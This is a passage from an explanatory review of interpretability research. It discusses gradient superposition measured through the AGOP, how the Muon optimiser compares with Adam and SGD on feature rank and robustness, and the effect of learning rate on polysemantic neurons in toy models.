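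It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to large models. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in the output layers of four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They expect weight decay to suppress superposition in such models but didn't test this.

### Gradient superposition

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, use the word "superposition" for something else. Their gradient superposition describes how strongly a network's outputs respond to its inputs, and how much different inputs share the same response. To measure it, they calculate the AGOP of the whole network,

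$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big],$$

where the matrix $J(x)$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each input. Their measure is $F$, the Frobenius norm of $G$, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues.

For example, an AGOP with eigenvalues 1 and 1 has $F = 1.41$, and one with eigenvalues 2 and 0 has $F = 2$. The total sensitivity is the same, but $F$ is higher when all of the sensitivity is in one direction. $F$ also rises if the network becomes more sensitive in every direction.

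The researchers trained 152 language models of different depths and widths, with 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. Among models of the same size with at least 10 million parameters, those with a lower loss tended to have a smaller $F$. The correlation between loss and $F$ was at least 0.95 at each of the five largest sizes, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million parameters.

We can learn little about neurons from this result, because $F$ depends only on the function that the network computes. Two networks that compute the same function have the same $F$, even if one has monosemantic neurons and the other polysemantic ones. Sun and colleagues state that $F$ isn't a count of features.

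They suggest that $F$ and the loss rise together when a network fits noise. In linear regression, for example, suppose the training inputs barely vary along some direction, so its singular value is 0.1. Noise of 0.3 along that direction then produces a coefficient of 3, which increases both the error on new data and the sensitivity to the input.

A small $F$ isn't evidence of well-separated features either. The researchers trained a toy model on 40,000 examples, and its loss was 0.9932. Always predicting the average of the training data gave a slightly lower loss of 0.9924, with $F = 0$ because the prediction ignores the input.

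### Comparing optimisers

Changing the optimiser alters the updates while the architecture and data stay the same. Muon suits such a test because it makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with Adam and SGD on image classifiers, and with Adam alone on language models of 124 million and 354 million parameters. Models trained with Muon had hidden states with a higher effective rank, and their features were more robust to corrupted inputs and more useful for new tasks.

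The higher rank doesn't show whether the neurons became more monosemantic, because rotating the activations changes what each neuron encodes without changing the rank.

Different optimisers can also lead a network to learn different features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD and Muon on data in which a digit and a pixel both carry information about the label. The final network relied more on the pixel when trained with Muon. A fair comparison of polysemantic neurons would therefore require checking which features each network has learned, since a network with fewer features has fewer that could share neurons.

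As of early October 2026, no study appears to have varied the rank of the updates or the optimiser and then measured how many features each neuron encodes. The closest available evidence comes from varying the learning rate. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks trained with low learning rates had many polysemantic neurons, most of which responded to most of the features. Higher learning rates produced many neurons that each responded to a single feature.

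Galanti and colleagues found that, with weight decay, higher learning rates lower the rank of the weights. If the same is true in these toy models, lower rank accompanied less neuron sharing, the opposite of what the argument implies. But the learning rate also affects which solution training reaches in ways unrelated to rank. For example, the monosemantic neurons had strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input is strong.
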